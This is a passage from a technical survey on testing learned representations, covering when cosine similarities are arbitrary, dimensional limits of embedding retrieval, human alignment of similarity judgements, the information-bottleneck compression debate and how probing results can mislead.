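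The second objective penalises the users and the items separately. In the toy shop, the squared lengths of the four vectors add up to 8 before the rescaling and about 204 after it, so training would not produce the rescaled version. The only remaining freedom is to rotate all the vectors together, which doesn't change cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best ones for judging similarity. They also cite earlier work in which the first objective predicted held-out data better, so a team that chooses its objective by accuracy may choose the one that leaves cosines undetermined.

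Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, because different layers often have different penalties, each of which implicitly sets a scale. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that any invertible linear change to a representation preserves its information but can change the cosines between its vectors.

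One remedy is to train on the cosine, as InfoNCE usually does. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the training objective is at fault and that vectors should have length 1 throughout training. Scaling them to length 1 only after training doesn't help, because the cosine already ignores length.

Bouhsine's proof that fixing the items' lengths removes the freedom has a gap, because it doesn't cover rescalings that lengthen one coordinate and shorten another. At length 1, the toys are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.4 and the second by 0.2 moves them to (0.99, 0.14) and (0.99, −0.14). Both still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.96. A third toy at (1, 0) would prevent this, because stretching the first coordinate would change that toy's length. A catalogue with enough varied items also prevents it, so the advice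 is sound in practice.

To test a model for this problem, one can rescale a coordinate in one set of vectors, undo the change in the other set, and recompute the whole training objective, including the penalties. If the objective doesn't change, the cosines within each set are arbitrary. Someone without access to the objective can train the model twice with different random starts and compare the cosines of the same pairs. Different cosines suggest a problem, but similar ones are weaker evidence that there isn't one, because the same optimiser may reach the same arbitrary scale each time. If the cosines are arbitrary, Steck and colleagues suggest comparing users by their predicted scores for every item. In the toy shop, these scores are (2, 0) and (0, 2) under any rescaling.

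### How many comparisons the space can hold

Even when training determines the score, the space may have too few dimensions for a search to return every pair of objects. Take the original four objects, with the mouse at (1, −1), the elephant at (1, 1), the bicycle at (−1, −1) and the truck at (−1, 1), and a search that returns the two with the largest dot products with the query. No query can return the mouse and the truck together. They are at opposite corners, so their scores add up to zero and at least one of them scores zero or less. The elephant and the bicycle are also opposite each other, so at least one of them scores zero or more, which is at least as high as the lower of the mouse and truck scores. The third coordinate that made all seven groupings possible for a linear readout also makes all six pairs retrievable.

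Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a search needs if every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$ must be the top result for some query. They required a margin $\gamma$, meaning that with all vectors at length 1, each relevant document must outscore each irrelevant one by at least $2\gamma$. The number of dimensions $d$ then satisfies

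$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. Two queries that return different sets must be at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries don't overlap. These balls fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$, which has room for at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ of them. With a million documents and a margin of 0.1, the lower bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of 100.

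Current embeddings have more dimensions than that, but Weller and colleagues argued that the number actually needed is much higher. They optimized the query and document vectors directly with InfoNCE, without an encoder, and used the same queries for training and testing. Every pair of documents had its own query, and they added documents until training could no longer get every query right. This happened at around 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 120 in 20, and 626 in 45. A cubic curve fitted to such results predicts a limit of about 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, which is too few for web search.

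Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, started from the opposite observation, that embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions work for searching billions of items. Their answer depends on the difference between sign rank and margin. The sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which every relevant document can score above zero and every irrelevant one below zero, even if only slightly. The margin is how far the closest score is from zero when all vectors have length 1. If the margin is tiny, rounding a vector or changing a word in a document can move a score to the wrong side of zero.

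The sign rank is at most $2k+1$ however many documents there are, so five dimensions are enough to make every pair of documents retrievable. But for pairs from 50,000 documents, the known construction guarantees a margin of only about $10^{-20}$, which is too small to be useful in practice. If every set of $k$ documents must be retrievable, the largest possible margin is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, however many dimensions are used. Bangachev and colleagues proved that, for $n$ documents, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log n$ is enough to get close to this margin. For a fixed $k$, going from a million documents to a billion multiplies that number by only 1.5.

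These results weaken the pessimistic reading of the earlier ones. For sets of 100, the largest possible margin is about 0.05, so no number of dimensions can achieve the margin of 0.1 used in the 425-dimension bound. The cubic curve also reflects the choice of loss, because training with InfoNCE failed to find arrangements that exist. When Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment on pairs with a sigmoid loss, which classifies each query-document pair separately as a match or a non-match, training succeeded in close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents.

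Having too few dimensions can do much more damage when the data are triplets, which are judgments of the form "A is closer to B than to C". Placing items at random on a line satisfies about half of any set of triplets, so 50% is the baseline. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, proved that for any $D$ of at least 240, some set of triplets can be fully satisfied in $D$ dimensions, but every embedding with fewer than a certain fraction of $D$ dimensions satisfies barely more than half of them.

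These cases use random triplets, with the number of triplets proportional to $D$ times the number of items. An embedding in $D$ dimensions can satisfy all of them, but no embedding in far fewer dimensions does much better than guessing, because it has too little freedom to fit so many random answers.

This is consistent with the optimistic result about retrieval. In the random triplets, the number of unrelated comparisons involving each item is proportional to $D$, while each query in the retrieval problem has only $k$ relevant documents. In both cases, the dimensions needed depend mainly on the number of unrelated constraints on each item or query, and much less on the number of items.

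Real judgments are also far from random, because knowing that a mouse is more like an elephant than like a truck helps to predict the answers for other animals. Arvanitakis and colleagues cite tests of six text encoders in which removing up to half of the dimensions at random reduced performance by less than 10%, and performance fell rapidly only after about 90% had been removed. It is therefore sensible to shorten an embedding step by step and measure its accuracy on the comparisons that matter. If accuracy hardly changes until most dimensions are gone, adding more will probably not help. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) gives formulas for predicting retrieval performance from the number of dimensions.

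Arvanitakis and colleagues also proved that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, finding an embedding that satisfies noticeably more than half of the triplets is NP-hard in the worst case, even when some embedding satisfies nearly all of them. This holds for any number of dimensions. The conjecture is a claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Because the result concerns the worst case, training can still work on ordinary data.

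### When the space is large enough and search still fails

To test how well real models handle many combinations of documents, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Exactly two documents answer each query. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

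The table gives recall, the percentage of relevant documents that appear among the top results. The first six systems are embedding models from 2025 or earlier that store one vector per document. GTE-ModernColBERT stores a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and BM25 is a traditional method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The last row gives the recall that would result from choosing documents at random.

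| System | Dimensions | 50,000 documents, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 | 46 documents, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9% | 38.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini Embeddings | 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3% | 29.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% | 73.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 3.3% | 19.4% | 76.0% |
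| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 54.8% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| BM25 | word counts | 93.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Random choice | none | 0.2% | 4.3% | 43.5% |

Scores generally rose with the number of dimensions, which Weller and colleagues took as support for their theory. But a shortage of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because their directly adjusted vectors handled 46 documents in 12 dimensions, and these models have at least 1,024.

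Further training on similar queries about other things raised recall in the top ten to at most 2.8%. Training on the test queries raised recall in the top two to 96.5%. The model could evidently store the right arrangement, but it didn't learn a rule that worked for new queries. BM25 has such a rule built in, but it relies on exact word matches. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things in the 46 documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by about 89% and Qwen3 Embedding's by about 39%.

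Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, show how to tell a bad space from a bad query encoder. They freeze the document vectors, ignore the wording of each query, and search for the query vector that best ranks the relevant documents above the rest. They use a ranking support vector machine, a standard method that looks for a $q$ satisfying $q \cdot (x_p - x_n) > 0$ for every relevant document $p$ and irrelevant document $n$. In the toy square, the best vector for "mouse and truck" can return only one of them, so recall for that query cannot exceed 50%.

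This ceiling was above 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets, even for documents embedded by DistilBERT, a small, old model with 768 dimensions. Real query encoders rarely got above 50%. On BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning, two encoders reached 96% and 98% recall on the training queries after further training, but only 15% and 25% on new ones. On LIMIT, a Qwen3 model learned the training queries perfectly but scored only 6.8% on the others, while a model with a vector for each token scored 99.8%.

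The search for $q$ uses the right answers, so the ceiling may be higher than an encoder can reach. The search shows that a suitable query vector exists, but the wording of the query may give an encoder little help in finding it. Wikum and colleagues also caution that part of the gap comes from their training set-up. But they did construct a task that a small network could perform perfectly and that would take exponentially many steps to learn from aggregate statistics, which is roughly how ordinary gradient training learns. The task is artificial, and simple algebra on individual examples solves it quickly.

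One vector per document is not enough for some tasks. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of searches for which single vectors must be exponentially large, while sets of vectors can stay at a manageable size. On their benchmark, ANDOR, further training helped single-vector models only marginally but helped models with several vectors substantially. A high ceiling in Wikum and colleagues' test suggests improving the query encoder, while a low ceiling suggests improving the document embeddings.

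### Whether people would agree with the distances

The checks so far take the right answers as given. To test whether distances match human judgment, researchers often use the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The remaining two count as the most similar pair. The model's pick is the picture left out of the pair with the closest embeddings. The usual score is the share of triplets on which the model and the person agree, and random guessing scores 33%.

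Many of these judgments concern THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used the judgments to compare many vision networks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet classified its photographs better, but their similarities weren't consistently closer to people's. A linear transformation trained on the judgments brought the networks' similarities substantially closer to people's, both on new THINGS pictures and on two datasets whose similarity judgments were collected in another way.

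The stretched toy vectors suggest why such a simple change can help. Giving size less weight was enough to change the mouse's nearest neighbour from the bicycle to the elephant. A vision network may likewise have the necessary information but give some property too much weight.

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, went further and retrained the networks. They first trained a teacher model to imitate human judgments, then used its judgments on a much larger set of images, called AligNet, to adjust other vision models. They tested the adjusted models on new human judgments at three levels: broad categories, fine distinctions within a category, and the boundaries between classes.

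Adjustment improved the models most on broad categories, where they then matched people's judgments on 65.7% to 68.6% of triplets. A large vision transformer, which had the lowest score before adjustment, nearly doubled it and ended with the highest. The adjusted models scored 58.9% to 62.9% on fine distinctions and 93.1% to 94.2% on class boundaries.

People agreed with each other on 61.9% of the triplets testing broad categories and 89.2% of those testing class boundaries, and the models agreed with people more often than that on both. The models may have just learned the majority view, without understanding human similarity better than people do. If 70% of people choose one picture and 30% another, a model that always gives the popular answer agrees with 70% of them, but two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time.

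### Which properties make two objects similar

An odd-one-out score measures agreement without giving reasons for it. To recover the reasons, researchers look for a small set of non-negative coordinates that would produce the observed similarities. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, give a general method for this. It first turns odd-one-out choices into a similarity for each pair of objects:

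$$s_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{m_{ij} + 2}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the number of triplets that contained both objects, and $c_{ij}$ is the number of those triplets in which people kept them together. If a dog and a cow appeared together in eight triplets and people kept them together in six, their similarity is 7/10. The constants added in the formula prevent a few answers from producing an extreme value. The 1,854 objects form more than a billion triplets, so people can judge only a small sample. The method treats pairs that nobody saw as unknown.

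The method then looks for a table $W$, with one row per object and no negative numbers, such that $S \approx WW^\top$, so the similarity of two objects is approximately the dot product of their rows. Suppose the rows are (0.8, 0.5) for the mouse, (0.8, 0) for the elephant and (0, 0.5) for a toy car, where the first coordinate stands for "animal" and the second for "small". The similarity between the mouse and the elephant is 0.64, all from "animal", and the similarity between the mouse and the toy car is 0.25, all from "small".

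Ruling out negative numbers also limits rotation, which earlier made the coordinates hard to read. The elephant and the toy car have a similarity of 0, and two non-negative vectors in a plane can be at right angles only if each lies along an axis. The only change still possible is swapping the two coordinates. The constraint works less well when every object has some of every property. In simulations, Mahner and colleagues recovered the true dimensions accurately when each object had only a few of them, and less accurately as the dimensions overlapped more.

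The method chooses the number of dimensions by hiding some similarities, fitting the table to the rest and keeping the number that best predicts the hidden ones. Hiding similarities at random can favour too many dimensions, because the remaining similarities may already determine the hidden ones. Mahner and colleagues avoid this by fitting the table to deliberately sparse data. They warn that extra dimensions can look meaningful but describe only noise.

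The method found between 2 and 268 dimensions per dataset in human judgments, brain recordings from people and macaques, word associations and the activations of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Many dimensions had recognisable themes such as animacy, colour and food. The dimensions' average reliability across 30 fits from random starts was above 0.82 on every dataset. All 30 fits of a dataset used the same data, so this measures the algorithm's stability, and a new group of people might still produce different dimensions.

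Predicting other data is better evidence that the dimensions mean something. Dimensions from the word associations predicted separate human ratings of nine properties of words, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness.

### Explaining the score of one pair of texts

People often want to know why two particular texts scored as similar. This is hard to explain because the score depends on both texts at once, so no word has a contribution of its own. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0), "small" is (0, −1) and "large" is (0, 1), and a text's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. "Small animal" is then (1, −1), "large animal" is (1, 1), and their dot product is 0. Splitting it into pairs of words gives 1 for "animal" with "animal", −1 for "small" with "large", and 0 for the other two pairs, so the match and the conflict cancel out in the total.

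Real encoders do more than add up words, so checking what their distances mean takes more elaborate methods. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods into three groups.

One approach gives parts of the embedding fixed roles, so that the overall similarity score splits into scores for separate aspects. A model called S3BERT, for example, gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score and the different numbers lower it. Somebody has to choose the aspects and train the model to encode them.

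Another is to keep a vector for each token. ColBERT, a search model of this type, finds the best match in the document for each token of the query and adds up the matches:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{query}} \; \max_{j \,\in\, \text{document}} \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

A user can see which tokens matched and how much each match added to the score. This explanation can still mislead, because each token's vector also contains information from the words around it. A strong match at the word "bank" may be due more to "river" earlier in the sentence than to "bank" itself.

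The remaining approach works on an ordinary encoder and traces the similarity score back to pairs of input tokens. One such method, integrated Jacobians, starts from an uninformative input, moves gradually towards the real one, and adds up how the embedding responds along the way. This produces a table with one number for each pair of tokens. The exact version requires some retraining of the model, and its numbers add up to the similarity score, apart from a small error that the user can measure. An approximate version needs no retraining. Both versions take a lot of computation because they need two backward passes through the network for each coordinate of the embedding, or 1,536 passes for 768 coordinates.

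Numbers that add up to the score can still be wrong about what the network relied on, and Opitz and colleagues say that none of these methods is guaranteed to be faithful. They recommend treating each explanation as one piece of evidence and looking for agreement between independent methods. For example, several studies suggest that text embeddings take too little account of negation. In one of them, most search models did no better than random at ranking documents that differed only by a negation.

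## Testing whether a representation is simple

A representation can be simple because it keeps little of the input, or because later tasks are easy to learn from it. These properties don't always go together. The third coordinate added to the toy vectors earlier was a function of the other two, so it gave no new information, but it made one more grouping easy to learn. Researchers can use information theory to measure how much of the input a representation keeps. To measure ease of learning, they train small models on the representation and see how well they perform.

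### How much a representation keeps

Entropy, $H(X)$, measures uncertainty about $X$ in bits. If $X$ is one of eight equally likely objects, its entropy is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions can identify it. The mutual information between $X$ and a representation $T$ is the amount by which knowing $T$ reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X|T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

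Let the eight objects be the original four and four that move through water: a shrimp, a whale, a kayak and a tanker. Together, the eight cover every combination of kind (animal or vehicle), size and surroundings. The label $Y$, "animal or vehicle", needs only 1 bit.

| What the encoder outputs | Bits about the input | Bits about kind | Bits about size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
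| Kind | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kind, size and surroundings | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A representation is sufficient for a label if $I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)$, meaning it keeps everything in the input that helps predict the label. It is minimal if no other sufficient representation keeps less of the input. Encoding all three properties is sufficient for predicting kind, but it keeps 2 bits more than necessary. Encoding kind alone is both sufficient and minimal, but it doesn't help predict size.

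The information bottleneck objective puts both quantities in one score, which the encoder should make as low as possible:

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

One bit about the label is worth $\beta$ bits about the input. Lower scores are better. With $\beta = 2$, the three encoders in the table score 0, −1 and 1, so encoding kind is best. With $\beta = 0.5$, they score 0, 0.5 and 2.5, so encoding nothing is best. Some methods train encoders directly on this objective.

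### Whether networks compress as they train

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training compresses representations even without an objective that rewards compression. They trained small networks to classify 4,096 patterns of 12 bits. To measure information, they divided the range of each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as identical. The representations gained information about the label during a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. The paper attributed the compression to randomness in the training algorithm, which updates the weights using small random samples of the data. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also believed that compression was the main reason networks didn't overfit, or fit their training examples at the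 expense of new ones.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) disputed all of this. The original networks used the tanh function, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more outputs end up near these limits, and so in the two outermost bins. When Saxe and colleagues switched to ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. Tanh networks compressed even when every update used all the data instead of a random sample. Some networks compressed but still overfitted, and others worked well on new data without compressing.

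A network without added noise generally has infinite mutual information between its input and its continuous activations, so any finite figure comes from grouping the activations into bins, which are not part of the network. Suppose four inputs produce activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With bins of width 0.25, each value falls in its own bin, and the measured information is 2 bits. If training halves all four activations, they occupy only two bins and the measurement drops to 1 bit, even though doubling the values would recover the originals.

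*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts how the exchange became heated. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics didn't know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no phases, but another group, using a new estimator, found them in that ReLU network. Schwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lists more studies that observed compression with ReLU, including one where it appeared only when training penalised large weights.

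Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the estimation problem by training networks whose neurons could take only a few values, so that they could calculate the information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. With tanh, the last hidden layer was the only hidden layer that compressed, and with ReLU, none did. Binning alone therefore doesn't explain the original finding, but the finding doesn't hold for networks in general.

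*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) surveyed 20 sets of experiments. Six found compression, five didn't, and nine had inconsistent results. Geiger concluded that the apparent compression was often geometric, with activations shrinking or clustering as in the halving example. Geiger also found stronger evidence against a causal link between compression and success on new data than for one, so the requirement of minimality "appears unnecessary".

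In one experiment, Saxe and colleagues trained a network on 30 inputs that mattered to the task and 70 that didn't. The network's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs eventually fell during training, but its total information about the input showed no compression phase. This suggests that to find out whether an encoder ignores lighting, for example, it is better to measure how much information it keeps about lighting than how much it keeps in total.

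*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to language models, measuring information by comparing the direction of each activation with a set of random directions. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2, an open language model, information about the following text rose first, and the models then slowly approached the bottleneck's limit on compression. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then drifted away from the limit. Across 47 models, closeness to the limit correlated with average performance on six benchmarks at 0.52.

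This is some evidence that compression is correlated with quality in large models, though it doesn't show that one causes the other. Conklin and colleagues say their figures are useful for comparing models on the same data but are not estimates of the true entropy. Since the method relies on how activations spread over directions, Geiger's point about geometry probably applies here too.

### Short codes that rely on the wrong cue

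Suppose every dog in a set of photographs stands on grass and no other animal does. A code for "grass" and a code for "dog's face" each take 1 bit and predict the label "dog" perfectly. Both are therefore sufficient and minimal, but the grass code will fail on photographs of dogs indoors.

To tell such codes apart, Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, ask what would happen to the label if someone changed the feature. They write $Y(Z=z)$ for the label that a picture would receive if its feature $Z$ had the value $z$. A representation is non-spurious if adding the feature would be enough to produce the label, which they measure by the probability of sufficiency:

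$$PS = P\big(Y(Z=z)=y \;\big|\; Z\neq z,\; Y\neq y\big)$$

Adding grass to a picture of a cat doesn't make anyone label it a dog, so this probability is close to 0 for grass. Adding a dog's face would change the label. (This "sufficient" refers to causes and is different from the sufficiency defined above, which the grass code satisfies.)

A representation is efficient if removing the feature would remove the label. The measure is the probability of necessity:

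$$PN = P\big(Y(Z\neq z)\neq y \;\big|\; Z=z,\; Y=y\big)$$

A feature that represents "dog's face and four legs" does badly here, because erasing one leg turns it off even though the picture still shows a dog.

Wang and Jordan also define the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient for a label. This probability is at least the share of pictures that would get the label with the feature present minus the share that would get it with the feature absent. If people would label 90% of pictures "dog" with a dog's face edited in and 5% with it edited out, the probability is at least 0.85. For grass, the two shares would be about equal, so the bound would be close to 0.

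These values depend on the collection of pictures. If most pictures without a dog's face show dogs looking away, people will still label them "dog", and the face is no longer necessary. The values are also hard to estimate from ordinary data. Wang and Jordan give conditions under which this is possible, and report that an algorithm based on the combined measure avoided spurious features better than standard methods. But if every dog in the data stands on grass, analysis alone cannot separate the two cues, and the tester needs new or edited photographs.

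### How easily a task can be learned

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard a representation is to use. If each of the eight objects had a three-bit code and the codes were then shuffled, all 3 bits of information would remain, but there might no longer be a simple rule for telling which objects are animals. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan however hard the encryption is to break. By this measure, the raw input is also always at least as good as any representation of it.

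A common test uses a probe, a small model that predicts a property from a frozen representation. The tester computes vectors for a set of labelled examples, trains the probe on some of them and measures its accuracy or loss on the rest. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the right answer. Measured in bits, it is 1 if that probability is one half and 0 if it is 1.

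A single result can mislead because it depends on how many labelled examples the probe had. Whitney and colleagues recommend training the probe on samples of many sizes and plotting the average loss, $L(n)$, against the number of examples, $n$. They call this the loss-data curve, and most ways of scoring a representation with probes correspond to some part of it:

- Validation loss is the height of the curve at one chosen $n$. Reporting accuracy instead has the same drawback.
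- Mutual information corresponds to the height that the curve approaches with unlimited data, if the probe is flexible enough.
- Minimum description length is the area under the curve up to $n$, or $\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(i)$.
- Surplus description length counts only the area above a target loss $\varepsilon$, or $\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} [L(i)-\varepsilon]_+$.
- Epsilon sample complexity is the smallest $n$ at which $L(n) \le \varepsilon$.

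The name "description length" comes from a way of sending labels. The sender and receiver both have the representations, and both train the same probe on the labels sent so far. The better the probe predicts the next label, the fewer bits the sender needs to send it. If the task is easy to learn, the total message is therefore short.

To see how rankings can change, suppose representation A is a copy of the label that is wrong 11% of the time. A probe can use it almost at once, but the probe's loss stays at 0.5 bits however much data it gets. Representation B contains the answer in a complicated form. The probe's loss on B is 1 bit with up to 100 labelled examples, then drops to 0.1 bits once the probe learns the rule. The target loss in the last two columns is 0.2 bits.

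| Labelled examples | Loss, A | Loss, B | Description length, A | Description length, B | Surplus, A | Surplus, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 25 | 50 | over 15 | over 40 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 110 | over 60 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 500 | 190 | over 300 | 80 |

A tester using either loss or description length would choose A with 50 examples and B with 1,000, but the two measures disagree with 200. A representation's surplus is only a lower bound until the representation reaches the target, so a tester with 50 examples learns that it is too early to decide. A never reaches the target, but once B does, its surplus stays at 80 and its sample complexity at 101, however much data the tester adds.

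The choice of target still matters. At a target of 0.6, A succeeds immediately and B needs 101 examples, so A is better for someone who can tolerate that much error. If the target is lower than the unavoidable noise in the labels, no model can reach it. In *Representation quality and the complexity of learning*, an article about the same work, Whitney and colleagues (2020) suggest training a model on plenty of raw data and setting the target slightly above its loss.

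The rankings also changed on real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the compressed code from an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input) trained on digits. With 60 labels, the autoencoder had the lowest loss, at 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the CIFAR-10 network and 1.54 for the pixels. With 31,936 labels, it had the highest, at 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.10 for the pixels. The CIFAR-10 network needed 3,395 labels to reach a loss of 0.1, the pixels needed all 31,936, and the autoencoder never reached it. The autoencoder's code was the simplest in the sense that it kept little, and it presumably left out details that the probe could have used when it had more labels.

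### How probes mislead

A powerful probe can succeed through its own computation, which the tester then credits to the representation. With enough data and a large enough network, a probe can recognise dogs from raw pixels, but this only shows that the pixels contain the necessary information. A weak probe can fail even when the representation contains all the information it needs. For example, a linear probe can't group the mouse with the truck using the original toy vectors.

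*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about how powerful a probe should be. Some want the simplest possible probe, to avoid crediting the representation with work the probe did. Others want the most powerful one available, because a weaker probe underestimates how much information the representation contains. Much of this disagreement goes away once the tester says which kind of simplicity they are testing. A powerful probe is better for finding out what information a representation keeps, and a weak one for finding out what information is easy to use.

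Spiridonov and colleagues measure how well a probe can reconstruct a layer's input from its output in image networks. They start with a linear probe, add larger nonlinear parts, and run the same tests on a layer of the same shape with random weights. Where a layer narrowed its input, larger probes kept recovering more, so no single score was final. Comparing the trained layer with the random one was more dependable, since the linear and largest probes gave the same result for which layer kept more in 18 of 20 cases.

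Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, test whether a probe is memorising. The tester gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Suppose a large probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and the random labels with 90%, while a linear probe scores 92% and 55%. The linear probe's result is better evidence about the representation, even though its accuracy on the real task is lower.

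A property can also be easy to decode without influencing what the network does. In the toy example, the readout that picks out animals does not use the size coordinate. A probe would recover size perfectly, but changing the size coordinate would never change the readout's output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that real representations may keep information irrelevant to the prediction. Transformers are especially likely to, because their layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to hinder compression. To find out whether a network uses a property, the tester has to change that property in the activation and see whether the output changes.

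### High scores for meaningless targets

Researchers often use probes to predict properties of a word from its embedding, such as whether a raven is a bird. A good score supposedly shows that the embedding contains this knowledge. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to use this method but ended up arguing against it. They built on experiments that an overlapping team reported in *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025).

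The embeddings came from BERT, an older language model, and the properties came from three datasets. The McRae and Buchanan datasets list features that people associate with words, and the Binder dataset contains ratings of how strongly each word relates to 62 qualities, such as taste and brightness. The probe was partial least squares, a linear method that maps embeddings to properties through a small number of dimensions. For McRae and Buchanan, the score is F1, which measures how well the probe's ten highest-ranked features match the true ones. For Binder, the score is a rank correlation.

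| Target | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real features predicted from themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled features | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Differences in word length | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the quality, and the probe still scored 0.71, almost as well as on the real ratings. They suspect this is because the new values contain many ties. Another likely reason is that the ranking of qualities hardly varies between words. "Dog" is two letters shorter than "taste" and three shorter than "bright", while "crow" is one and two letters shorter, so the order is the same. A probe could score well by ignoring the embedding and giving nearly the same ranking for every word.

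*LLMs Explain't* describes the scores for shuffled features as nearly equal to the real ones, but the shuffled scores are less than half as high on all three datasets. They do show that a score well above the random-number baseline can come from the structure of the data, since each word kept its original number of features.

We can estimate the highest score a probe can reach by having it predict the features from themselves. On McRae, that score was only 0.27, because 67% of the features belong to a single word and the probe can't learn them from other words. A score of 0.25 on McRae is therefore close to the maximum, and comparing it with the 0.74 on Binder is weak evidence about which properties BERT represents better.

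In another test, Herasimchyk and colleagues gave each McRae word random categories, so that a raven might become a fruit or a building. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This small drop is less damning than it seems, because most of the target was still correct. An average word has 13 features, and a raven has only three categories.

A different measure separated real targets from meaningless ones better. It is the share of each word's ten nearest neighbours in the true data that are also neighbours in the probe's predictions. On Binder, this share was 56% for the real ratings, 30% for the word lengths and 19% for shuffled features. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the probes detect which words are similar, but not which properties make them similar. Their experiments weaken the case for treating high scores as evidence of specific knowledge, but they don't show that the embeddings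 lack that knowledge.

### Controls for a tester

The first four controls below need no new data, and the first three would have exposed the word-length result or the memorising probe.

| Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Give the average or most common answer every time, without using the representation | The probe does hardly any better |
| Shuffle the labels, or give each item a fixed random one, while keeping their number and frequency the same | The probe still scores well |
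| Run the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained encoder of the same shape | The trained representation does no better |
| Predict the target from itself | The ceiling is too low for scores to differ much |
| Fix a target loss, then vary the size of the probe and the number of labelled examples | No representation reaches the target, or the ranking depends on the probe |
| Change the property in the activation and run the rest of the network | The output stays the same, so the network may not use the property |
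| Test on inputs where a likely shortcut, such as grass, no longer goes with the label | The score drops sharply |

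## Testing whether a representation signals its own confidence

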